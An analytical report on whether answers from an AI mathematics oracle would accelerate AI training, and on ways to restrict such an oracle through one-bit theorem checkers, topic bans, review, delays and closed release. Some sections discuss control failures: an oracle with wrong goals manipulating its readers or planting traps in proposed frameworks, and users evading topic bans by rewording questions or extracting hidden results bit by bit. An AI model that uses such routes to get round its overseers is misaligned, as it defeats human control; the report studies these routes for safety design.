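In the October release, useful answers are most likely to come from theoretical computer science. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 families of results in this field, covering 73 papers. The sorting below is this report's own and is based on the families' titles, so a specialist might move several families.

- **Usable in AI training now:** none.
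- **Possibly useful through their ideas:** 11 families.
- **No visible connection:** 29 families.

A family is in the middle group if its title names a calculation or a problem that AI developers also deal with.

| Subject of the result | Related problem in AI development |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Most of the arithmetic in training |
| Exact Fourier transforms | Processing sound, and some alternatives to the Transformer |
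| Log-concave sampling | Generating random examples from a model |
| Memory–sample bounds for regression | Trading an optimizer's memory against training data |
| Polynomial threshold functions | Learning simple yes-or-no classifiers |
| The k-median problem | Sorting data into clusters |
| Edit distance | Finding near-duplicates in training text |
| Weisfeiler–Leman refinement | Knowing which networks a graph neural network can tell apart |
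| The k-server problem | Deciding what to keep in fast memory |
| Scheduling on three machines | Running jobs that depend on each other |
| Bin packing | Fitting texts of different lengths into fixed-length training sequences |

Matrix multiplication is the topic closest to AI training, but the known algorithms that achieve the new exponent are faster only on matrices far too large for any computer to handle.

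Log-concave sampling is an example of how an abstract result could be relevant to AI and still not apply. A probability density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with the bell curve, whose logarithm is −x²/2 plus a constant. A sampling program looks up the density or its slope at different points to draw random examples. In the October result, the number of lookups grows more slowly than any fixed power of the problem's size. Many image generators also follow slopes, from random noise towards realistic pictures. But the density of realistic pictures has many separate peaks, perhaps one around cats and another around cars with almost nothing in between, so it isn't log-concave and the theorem doesn't cover it. Somebody might still adapt the technique to generate pictures in fewer steps.

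The memory–sample bounds concern a trade-off that developers know well, between how much memory a learner uses and how many examples it needs. Suppose y is a weighted sum of d inputs, and a learner has to find the d weights from exact examples. With d examples it can solve for the weights directly, but this means storing about d² numbers. For a billion weights that is 10¹⁸ numbers, or two million terabytes at two bytes each. Gradient descent stores only about d numbers but needs more examples. Shampoo and SOAP make a similar trade, using extra memory to learn in fewer steps. A memory–sample lower bound gives the minimum number of examples for any method with limited memory. A developer could use it to avoid looking for an optimizer that can't exist, but it applies to a linear model and doesn't supply a better optimizer.

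Some of the 29 families in the last group look more practical than they are. The new method for multiplying integers is for numbers with enormously many digits, whereas AI chips multiply numbers of 4 to 32 bits. Other families, including one about factoring polynomials, show how to avoid random choices in tasks that programs already do quickly by using them.

About a third of the 40 families prove limits instead of giving methods. The best known is the Unique Games Conjecture, now a theorem. It implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than existing ones unless P = NP. One such problem is splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A developer who relies on one of these algorithms learns that its guarantee can't be improved, but the algorithm doesn't get any faster.

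### Aaronson's prediction

In an October 9 update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. His example was the new Fourier transform, which takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, with perhaps a few more or fewer nines. For a million samples, that saves less than one part in a trillion.

But he thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the results for this reason. He has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they will find new uses for them, some practical. He notes that AI systems could also understand and apply the ideas, though he would prefer people to stay at the centre of this work.

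The first weeks fit one part of this prediction, that a crude first result can improve quickly. Seven weeks after the October release, the exponent had fallen from 0.9999999999999 to about one half. Majdoddin also greatly reduced the input size at which Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm overtakes older methods. But neither improvement made the method useful on a real computer.

Understanding the papers may also take a long time. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data", and its October 26 announcement says that it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. If people have to digest the ideas first, an abstract answer could take years to lead to a faster training run. AI systems that can both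 explain a proof and write training code would shorten that time.

Aaronson's prediction is about science and technology in general. It could come true without helping AI developers much, since the ideas might be most useful in logistics or physics.

### What the published problems leave out

OpenAI asked about problems that mathematicians had made famous because they were deep or beautiful. Nobody seems to have picked 4,000 questions whose answers would reduce the cost of training, so it is not very surprising that the answers to the famous problems don't reduce it.

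A less obvious bias works in the same direction. When a mathematical problem stands in the way of something people need, they usually find a way around it, and the problem can then stay open for decades without holding anybody up. For example, programmers have fast tests for prime numbers even though the Riemann Hypothesis is still unproved, and they can find spanning trees quickly by using random choices. A list of old open problems therefore contains many questions whose answers practical people no longer need, and it would look very different from a list of the questions that training engineers got stuck on last month.

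It is hard to say exactly how OpenAI selected the problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hasn't shared its selection method or how often it failed. The first complaint still seems fair, but the second is only partly right, since OpenAI did publish figures on the number of problems it tried. OpenAI left a similar gap in August, when it released solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems it had tried without success.

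Companies also choose what to publish. They have reason to keep a method that makes training 10% cheaper secret, because it gives them an advantage only until competitors have it too. A proof about prime numbers reveals little to competitors and is good publicity. Gasarch is surprised that AI companies work on open problems at all, because mathematicians aren't a big market, and wonders whether the aim is publicity. If so, the results a company finds commercially useful are the least likely to be among those it publishes. Companies may also withhold answers because they are dangerous, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December with weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

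Even without these biases, the rate of useful answers could be fairly high and 40 families could still include none. If one result in 14 were usable in training, the chance of finding none in 40 independent results would be (13/14)⁴⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, 372 problems would yield about 27 useful answers. The October release is therefore good evidence that most abstract results don't help AI developers, but not strong evidence that an oracle asked hundreds of well-chosen questions would never help them.

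### Five fields compared

How directly a field leads to stronger AI depends only partly on how good its answers are. An answer has an effect sooner if people can use it without a laboratory or factory, copy it freely, and check it by machine. It has a larger effect if it bears on much of what drives AI progress. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Field | Laboratory or factory needed? | Free to copy? | Checkable by machine? | Share of AI progress it touches |
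|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | No | Yes | Yes, once formalized | Small so far |
| Algorithms and code | No | Yes | Yes, by running it | Large |
| Machine-learning experiments | No, but many AI chips | Yes | Partly, since small runs can mislead | Largest |
| Chip physics | Yes | The design, but not the factory | Partly, by simulation | Large, but slow |
| Biology | Usually | Often | Rarely | Almost none |

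Biology does badly on nearly every criterion. An AI system can send a protein design anywhere in a second, but somebody has to make the protein and see what it does, and a successful drug doesn't help anyone train a language model.

Chip physics matters much more for AI, because better chips increase the physical compute that a given budget buys. Gundlach's team attributed a 32-fold gain over ten years to hardware. But a new kind of transistor can't be used until a factory can produce it reliably, which usually takes years. Circuit design is closer to programming, since a computer can check whether a simplified circuit still gives the same outputs. But after AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for matrix multiplication, Google still had to wait for its next TPU to benefit.

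Pure mathematics has the same advantages as code in the first three tests. If an oracle proves a theorem, people all over the world can read the proof the same day, and a computer can confirm that it is correct. This is a reasonable argument for treating mathematics as a fast route, and it explains why people worry about the subject more than its reputation for uselessness would suggest.

But Lean confirms only that a theorem is true, while a developer wants to know whether it saves compute. Timing a kernel measures that directly. This is a large practical advantage for code, because an automated search can keep whatever runs faster without anybody understanding why. There is no similar automatic test of whether a theorem about infinitely wide networks will be useful in a real network.

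Code is also involved in more of AI progress. Kernels, optimizers, data filters and the programs that launch experiments are all code. A new theorem usually has to be implemented in code before it can help.

Machine-learning experiments are the most direct way for a developer to learn how well a model trains, but they are also the most expensive. Small experiments aren't always enough, as Nvidia's researchers found when SOAP failed on a larger model.

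### AI agents that do AI research

Companies already use AI agents for code and experiments, and these agents have improved fast. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, collects results up to April 2026. Anthropic is one of the companies trying to automate this work, but most of Clark's figures come from published tests.

In one test, Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks them to make it as fast as possible. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

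| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

The 52-times speedup in Anthropic's test is much larger than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training, mostly because the test begins with code that nobody has tuned, whereas Google's engineers had already worked on Gemini's for years. A company can't expect to make its main training run 52 times faster this way. The test is better evidence that agents now do quickly what used to take engineers days, which shortens the development of every new program.

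Agents also became much better at reproducing other people's research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code behind a research paper and has to install it, run it and answer questions about the output. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In MLE-Bench, agents build machine-learning systems for 75 past competitions, and the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. METR measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that AI systems complete half the time. This grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

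PostTrainBench is closer to the work AI companies do, and agents did worse on it. Each agent receives a small raw model and must train it further to do well on a particular test, in subjects such as mathematics, science, coding and health. The models trained by the best agents averaged 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers had released. Agents built on later models are stronger, so this gap may have narrowed.

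All these tests require the AI system to run code, which an oracle can't do. A user could run the code and report back, as in the search for faster kernels, but an agent that runs the code itself can make many more attempts in a day.

### Whether AI research needs new ideas

Clark argues that AI research is mostly patient engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the Transformer or the mixture of experts, but most of the work doesn't need one. AI systems could therefore automate much of AI research without being very creative. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement.

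He also doubted, in the spring, that AI could come up with radically new ideas. The mathematical evidence at the time supported him. A team using a Gemini model had gone through about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered even mildly interesting. The October release has made this evidence outdated, because OpenAI's model made progress on a larger share of problems, many of which specialists had been unable to solve for decades.

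This makes Clark's doubt about creativity look dated, but it doesn't undermine the rest of the argument. If most gains come from engineering, an AI system that excels at proofs helps with the smaller part of the work. Even the Transformer was developed through experiments rather than derived from a theorem.

### The best case for mathematics

The case for mathematics as the shortest route is mostly about cost. If each attempt at a problem costs $100 to $1,000, whether or not it succeeds, and 9.3% of attempts succeed, as in October, each success costs about $1,100 to $11,000. The study that fitted formulas for step size and batch size to 1,800 training runs used about $400,000 worth of chip time. The same money would buy about 37 to 370 mathematical answers. Attempting the problems would pay off if one answer in 37, or one in 370 at the lowest price, made such a study unnecessary.

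That seems possible. μP, a set of rules for carrying step sizes over from small models to large ones, has already replaced many expensive trials. Mathematical ability has also improved faster than most people expected, and the scarce skill may now be formulating useful questions.

### The best case against it

However, a success in October meant solving a problem, which doesn't necessarily remove the need for an experiment. μP is the only clear example of a derivation that made many experiments unnecessary, and even μP needed some experiments before developers could rely on it. An oracle limited to pure mathematics can't determine whether a real model satisfies a proof's assumptions.

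The same money could also pay for an agent that tries out changes to a training program and directly tests whether the program trains a better model or trains it faster. Code is as easy to copy as a theorem and usually easier to test. So it is hard to see why a developer in a hurry would start with an abstract field and hope for an application.

This argument is the stronger one for pure mathematics. On present evidence, number theory, topology and most of complexity theory are an indirect route to better AI, and coding agents with access to chips are a much more direct one. The argument doesn't support a rule that permits all of computer science, because that rule would also permit the algorithms and code that pass the same tests and affect much more of AI progress. Applied mathematics is in between. Optimization theory has contributed to training and probably will again, but usually together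 with experiments.

A company could run a fairer test by collecting 4,000 questions from its own training engineers, putting them to the kind of model that produced the October results, and counting how many answers saved compute in a real run. At $100 to $1,000 a question, the answers would cost $400,000 to $4 million, plus the cost of the trial runs. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford this and may already have done something like it, but neither would have much reason to publish the result.

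## Restricting the questions or the answers

An operator who wants mathematics from an oracle without speeding up AI training can limit what people ask, what the oracle may answer, or who sees the answers. The tightest limit would stop almost every answer that speeds up AI development, but would also remove most of the reasons to have an oracle. Looser limits keep more of the value, but most require somebody to recognize which answers would help AI developers.

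### One bit per theorem

Yudkowsky's Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is about as restricted as an oracle can be. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in standard set theory. A checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys the checker.

Yudkowsky reaches this design through a dialogue. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is clearly safer than one that acts. She proposes putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob objects that it could manipulate the people who read its messages. She then limits its answers to a few bits and asks it only which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of AI. Bob replies that an AI with the wrong goals could use even that choice to steer the future. When Alice proposes the theorem box, he agrees that it might work but says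 it is now useless.

The theorem box is safer than the policy question because the AI can't get a 1 for a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent and the checker has no bugs. A 0 means very little, because the AI may have failed to prove a true theorem or refused to.

Bob's complaint about usefulness comes from his work at MIRI, a research institute that studied the mathematics of safe AI. He says researchers there hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need, because most of the work is thinking of the theorem. He guesses that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own a week or a month ahead. Alice's example of a useful question was whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof. AI-assisted work answered that in November 2026, and the answer has no obvious use in making AI safe, so Bob seems to have been right about this example.

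The one-bit limit is very effective against AI acceleration. A developer could learn that a formula with 48 multiplications exists for four-by-four matrices, but would still have to find it. Knowing that the formula exists shows which searches to continue, but is much less useful than having the formula itself.

The main loophole is that a user can rebuild a hidden program one bit at a time by asking a long series of questions. Choosing all the theorems in advance makes this harder, because each question in the series normally depends on earlier answers. Suppose the two-bit programs 01 and 10 both pass some test. Questions written in advance would reveal that one passing program starts with 1 and that one ends with 1, but combining those answers gives 11, which fails the test. If only one program passes, questions written in advance are enough to find it, so the operator also needs to cap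 the number of theorems.

Alice finally asks whether the AI could suggest theorems as well as prove them. This worries Bob, because an AI that proposes a framework for building AI and proves something about it has ample opportunity to influence future systems. The proof could be valid while the framework contains a trap that nobody notices. Allowing suggestions would also release more of the answers that speed up AI, such as the idea behind Muon.

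### Whether a theorem prover could save the world

Yudkowsky calls an act pivotal if it changes the world enough to remove the immediate danger from AI. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post, quotes him as saying he would be "extremely interested" in a pivotal act that needed only machine-readable proofs. He imagines aliens who will trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard statement about whole numbers. A fairly shallow system that had memorized a huge number of proof patterns might then be enough to find the proof, and it might be much easier to build safely than a system that reasons about everything.

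The post suggests money as a substitute for the aliens. People would use a mathematics AI to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. They would spend it on an intelligence organization that looks for dangerous AI research, and then persuade the researchers to stop and governments to support a ban. For comparison, the post puts the CIA's yearly budget at $15 billion. The organization could also use the AI to attack common forms of cryptography and find flaws in software. Few people know both the mathematics and an industry well enough to pose profitable questions, so the post proposes that people start collecting them before the AI exists.

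One commenter objected that these are two plans, and that plenty of clever people are already trying to get rich with AI. The commenter thought the money would more likely come from a billionaire or a government, and the post's author said this was probably right. Another commenter warned that somebody would try to steal an oracle that earned so much. The author replied that it would sit in a shielded room with no internet connection, and that probably only a state could get it out.

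A bigger problem is that the plan gives up the one-bit limit. Users need the proofs and the algorithms inside them to make money, and the author expects that the AI will also need to be strong in computer science. An oracle that gives such answers could also supply better training methods, so the plan's first step could speed up the dangerous AI research that the plan is meant to stop.

### Publishing only checked proofs

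The next looser rule allows the whole proof to be released once a machine has checked it. This would permit most of the mathematics that has helped AI developers, including the μP rules for step sizes and the best polynomials for Muon. It would also let people obtain fast algorithms, since a proof that one exists usually contains the algorithm.

A proofs-only rule would stop answers that nobody can prove. AlphaEvolve's method for choosing tile sizes came from timing programs on a chip, and nobody has proved that evening out singular values makes a language model learn faster. Such answers have helped developers more than theorems have, so the rule is stricter than it looks. Applying it also doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is useful.

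Users would lose conjectures, explanations and any code that comes without a proof. Mathematicians would probably miss the explanations most, since a valid Lean proof can be almost impossible for a person to follow.

OpenAI was less restrictive in October 2026. It published papers, Lean proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results. The announcement covers revisions, citations and writing quality, but mentions no check for results that might speed up AI. That seems to have done no harm, since none of the results appears usable in training yet.

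### Banning topics

An operator could instead ban the subjects closest to AI training, such as optimization, learning theory and numerical linear algebra.

A user asks which chain of odd polynomials brings every number between 0.001 and 1 closest to 1. This is approximation theory, which isn't on the list of banned topics, so the operator allows it. The answer is a theorem used in the latest versions of Muon, so the ban fails to block something that helps AI training, though only by a few per cent at most.

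A user asks for a faster graph algorithm to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network. A strict operator rejects the question because it is about optimization. But the new algorithm has no known use in AI training, and the rejection deprives network planners of it. If the operator exempts graph theory, the ban misses questions about how to divide a model's calculations among thousands of chips, because users can also state those as graph problems.

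A user asks for a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications, and the operator rejects the question as numerical linear algebra. The user then asks how to write the sum of the eight terms aᵢⱼbⱼₖcₖᵢ, where i, j and k are each 1 or 2, as a sum of seven products. Each product must multiply one linear combination of the a's, one of the b's and one of the c's. The operator allows this as a question in algebra, but the answer is Strassen's method, because the c's only record which entries of the result each product goes into.

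So the ban is both too broad and too narrow, and anyone who knows some mathematics can get around it by rewording the question. It would also have stopped very little in October. Of the 11 families of results in theoretical computer science with some link to AI development, seven or eight fall under a banned heading, but none of those is usable in training now.

A ban broad enough to cover everything useful to AI would also block answers that other fields use. Airlines use optimization to schedule crews, doctors rely on statistics that overlap with learning theory, and engineers use numerical linear algebra to simulate bridges. The oracle would be left answering mostly questions in number theory and topology, where a ban is least needed.

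### Reviewing each answer

A reviewer who reads every answer could catch the polynomial theorem and let the network algorithm through, because it is difficult to judge how much an answer would accelerate AI capabilities.

Even checking that an answer is correct can take expert time. According to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a blog post on AI-discovered attacks on cryptography, anyone can run the code to confirm an attack that recovers secret keys within hours, but a subtle speedup of an attack that is still too slow to run is much harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to check what it states.

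Usefulness for AI training is even harder to judge. Researchers with large budgets and full access to Muon disagree on whether it saves 10% of the compute or half. A reviewer with only a proof can't do better, and running experiments to find out would mean doing the AI research that the rule is meant to slow down.

The number of answers is also a problem. An expert who spent one working day on each of the 722 papers in the October release would need about three years to review them all. Companies could automate part of this. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from 2024 for screening conversations about dangerous weapons, in which a cheap model scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. This might work for an explicit request for a better optimizer, but it would probably fail on a question disguised as a list of clauses. A model that could recognize useful mathematics in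 any disguise would also be very good at finding it for AI developers.

### Delaying the release

If operators hold back every answer for a year, they don't need to judge each one. Users eventually get the full value of an answer, unless they needed it sooner.

How much withholding an answer slows AI progress depends on the kind of answer. Withholding a one-off 10% gain for a year leaves developers about a month behind where they would have been, and they catch up as soon as they get the method. A year's delay to a theory that speeds up all later research by 41% would set developers back about five months, and they wouldn't recover that time when the theory came out. Delay therefore slows progress only a little when the answers are better kernels and optimizers. It slows progress more when the answers replace experiments, but such answers have been rare so far.

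### Releasing to a closed group

AI companies already limit some abilities to selected users. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026 but initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

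Releasing answers only to trusted users makes sense for security flaws, because those users can fix the flaws before attackers find them. But the experts best able to evaluate a better training method mostly work at AI companies, which would gain the most from using it. Releasing the method only to them would slow their smaller competitors but not the leaders, and it would concentrate the technology among fewer companies. Operators could instead choose academics without large computing clusters. This would keep most of the scientific value if the academics kept the method secret and didn't take jobs at AI companies.

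### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Companies have already withheld mathematical answers because of the danger. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these are flaws in the underlying mathematics, they have always existed. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

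They did publish the remedy, which is to switch to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to them over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had handled earlier results differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The contrast suggests that it is sensible to publish an attack if nobody depends on the broken scheme, and otherwise to give people time to replace the scheme first.

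Withholding answers also has drawbacks in cryptography, because cryptographers come to trust a scheme when it survives public attacks. The companies cite the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

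The December statement is itself a very short answer. It reveals little more than that the weaknesses exist and which standards are unaffected. That may be enough to prompt other people to look for the weaknesses, but users need the same information to switch to the unaffected standards.

### Why AI acceleration is harder to withhold

In cryptography, secrecy can end once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. A better optimizer doesn't exploit a flaw that anyone could patch, so there is no date after which publishing it becomes harmless. An operator could wait until methods for making AI safe are good enough, but nobody knows when that will be.

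The incentives also differ. A company that finds a weakness in internet encryption can't legitimately profit by exploiting it, and its own systems are at risk. But a method that cuts training costs by 10% saves a company $100 million on every billion-dollar run, and the company can use the method and keep it a trade secret. To slow AI down, the company would have to promise not to use the method, and outsiders who see only the finished model would struggle to tell whether it had kept that promise.

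Rediscovery may also be quick. Within a few months, Anthropic and OpenAI each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved VP ≠ VNP, and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. In the first two cases, the second company may have benefited from knowing that a proof existed. The cryptographic findings are better evidence because both companies made them before any announcement, though the time between the two discoveries is secret. If two companies have the same training method and only one gives it up, that company falls behind.

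Operators have less to gain from secrecy than cryptographers do, but they also have less reason to publish. Goldwasser's argument for publication works because public attacks help defenders choose better schemes, whereas publishing a faster training method gives nobody a comparable defence. It would mainly help AI companies that don't have the method yet.

### Safety uses of the same mathematics

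Tegmark and Omohundro, in their paper on provably safe systems, want people to accept software from powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A short program that people understand can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. An oracle would be well suited to producing such software and proofs, but a ban on computer science would prevent it from doing so.

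Proofs are most valuable where tests are unreliable. It takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears on one input in a million, but an attacker can search for it deliberately. A proof covers every input. Developers of stronger AI rarely need this certainty, because they can train a model and see whether the loss goes down. Checked proofs therefore seem to help safety more than capabilities, at least for ordinary software.

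This suggests listing the kinds of question that are allowed instead of banning topics. The operator could accept only statements about named programs, for example that an encryption library never reads memory it shouldn't, and release only the checked proofs. Users would get safer operating systems and better protection against hackers, including people who want to steal AI models. A request for a new optimizer wouldn't fit the required form. Neither would most of mathematics, which is a large loss, but among the stricter rules this is probably the best compromise between safety and usefulness.

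It doesn't make the AI itself safe. Nobody knows how to write "this model won't harm people" as a formula, and Bob's complaint applies again, because the hard part is finding the right theorem. A good theory of what models learn might help, since developers could predict dangerous abilities before training. But they could also run fewer experiments, and companies adopt anything that makes training cheaper, whereas safety measures often add costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A theory of learning would therefore probably help capabilities more than safety.

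### Whether developers' thresholds cover an oracle

AI companies have their own rules about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that the company's models cross if they can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration is likely.

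The first test concerns what a model can do. A general model that could replace the staff would meet it even if the company asked it only mathematics questions, but a system that can only do mathematics would not.

The second test measures results, so an oracle's answers could count, but the threshold is very high. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, and doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If the supply of chips still triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one. An oracle that does all the mathematics and makes half of the experiments unnecessary might speed up algorithmic research 1.8 times, which would give a combined gain of about 22-fold. A company could therefore benefit greatly from an oracle without reaching the threshold. Anthropic clarified in April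 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't stop anybody from asking for a better optimizer either. Anthropic says it would strengthen security, test its models' alignment, log all critical AI development and publish reports for outside review. The logs would at least show who had asked the oracle for what. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also commits at this threshold to pursuing goals from a separate safety roadmap, but Anthropic states in the policy that those goals aren't hard commitments.

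A limit on a system's abilities would cover an oracle more directly, because it would apply whether the system acts or only answers questions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### The proposed waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much stronger new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says could get longer over time.

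The rule covers an answer-only system because it regulates what people use the model for, whether or not the model can act. An engineer who asks the new model on the third day for a better optimizer breaks the rule.

Anthropic's version applies to research "aimed at" improving future models, so it's less clear whether it covers answers whose use for this is discovered later. A mathematician could ask about polynomials out of curiosity, and an engineer could notice afterwards that the answer helps improve models. Amodei also describes using AI to make the mathematical operations on chips more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did with its faster kernel, as one of many "mundane and unremarkable activities". The rule might also miss a specialized mathematics oracle that isn't a frontier model, even if its answers are very useful. Embedded evaluators, another of Amodei's five principles, could help when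 a use is discovered later, because outsiders with an employee's access could see what people ask and how they use the answers.

Even with perfect enforcement, the wait may not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a published forecasting model. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

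Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the total delay is 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

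A waiting period has even less effect on answers that an older model can supply. Google found its faster kernel with the Gemini models it had in 2025, and a company that has to wait 60 days before using its newest model can ask last year's model the same question.
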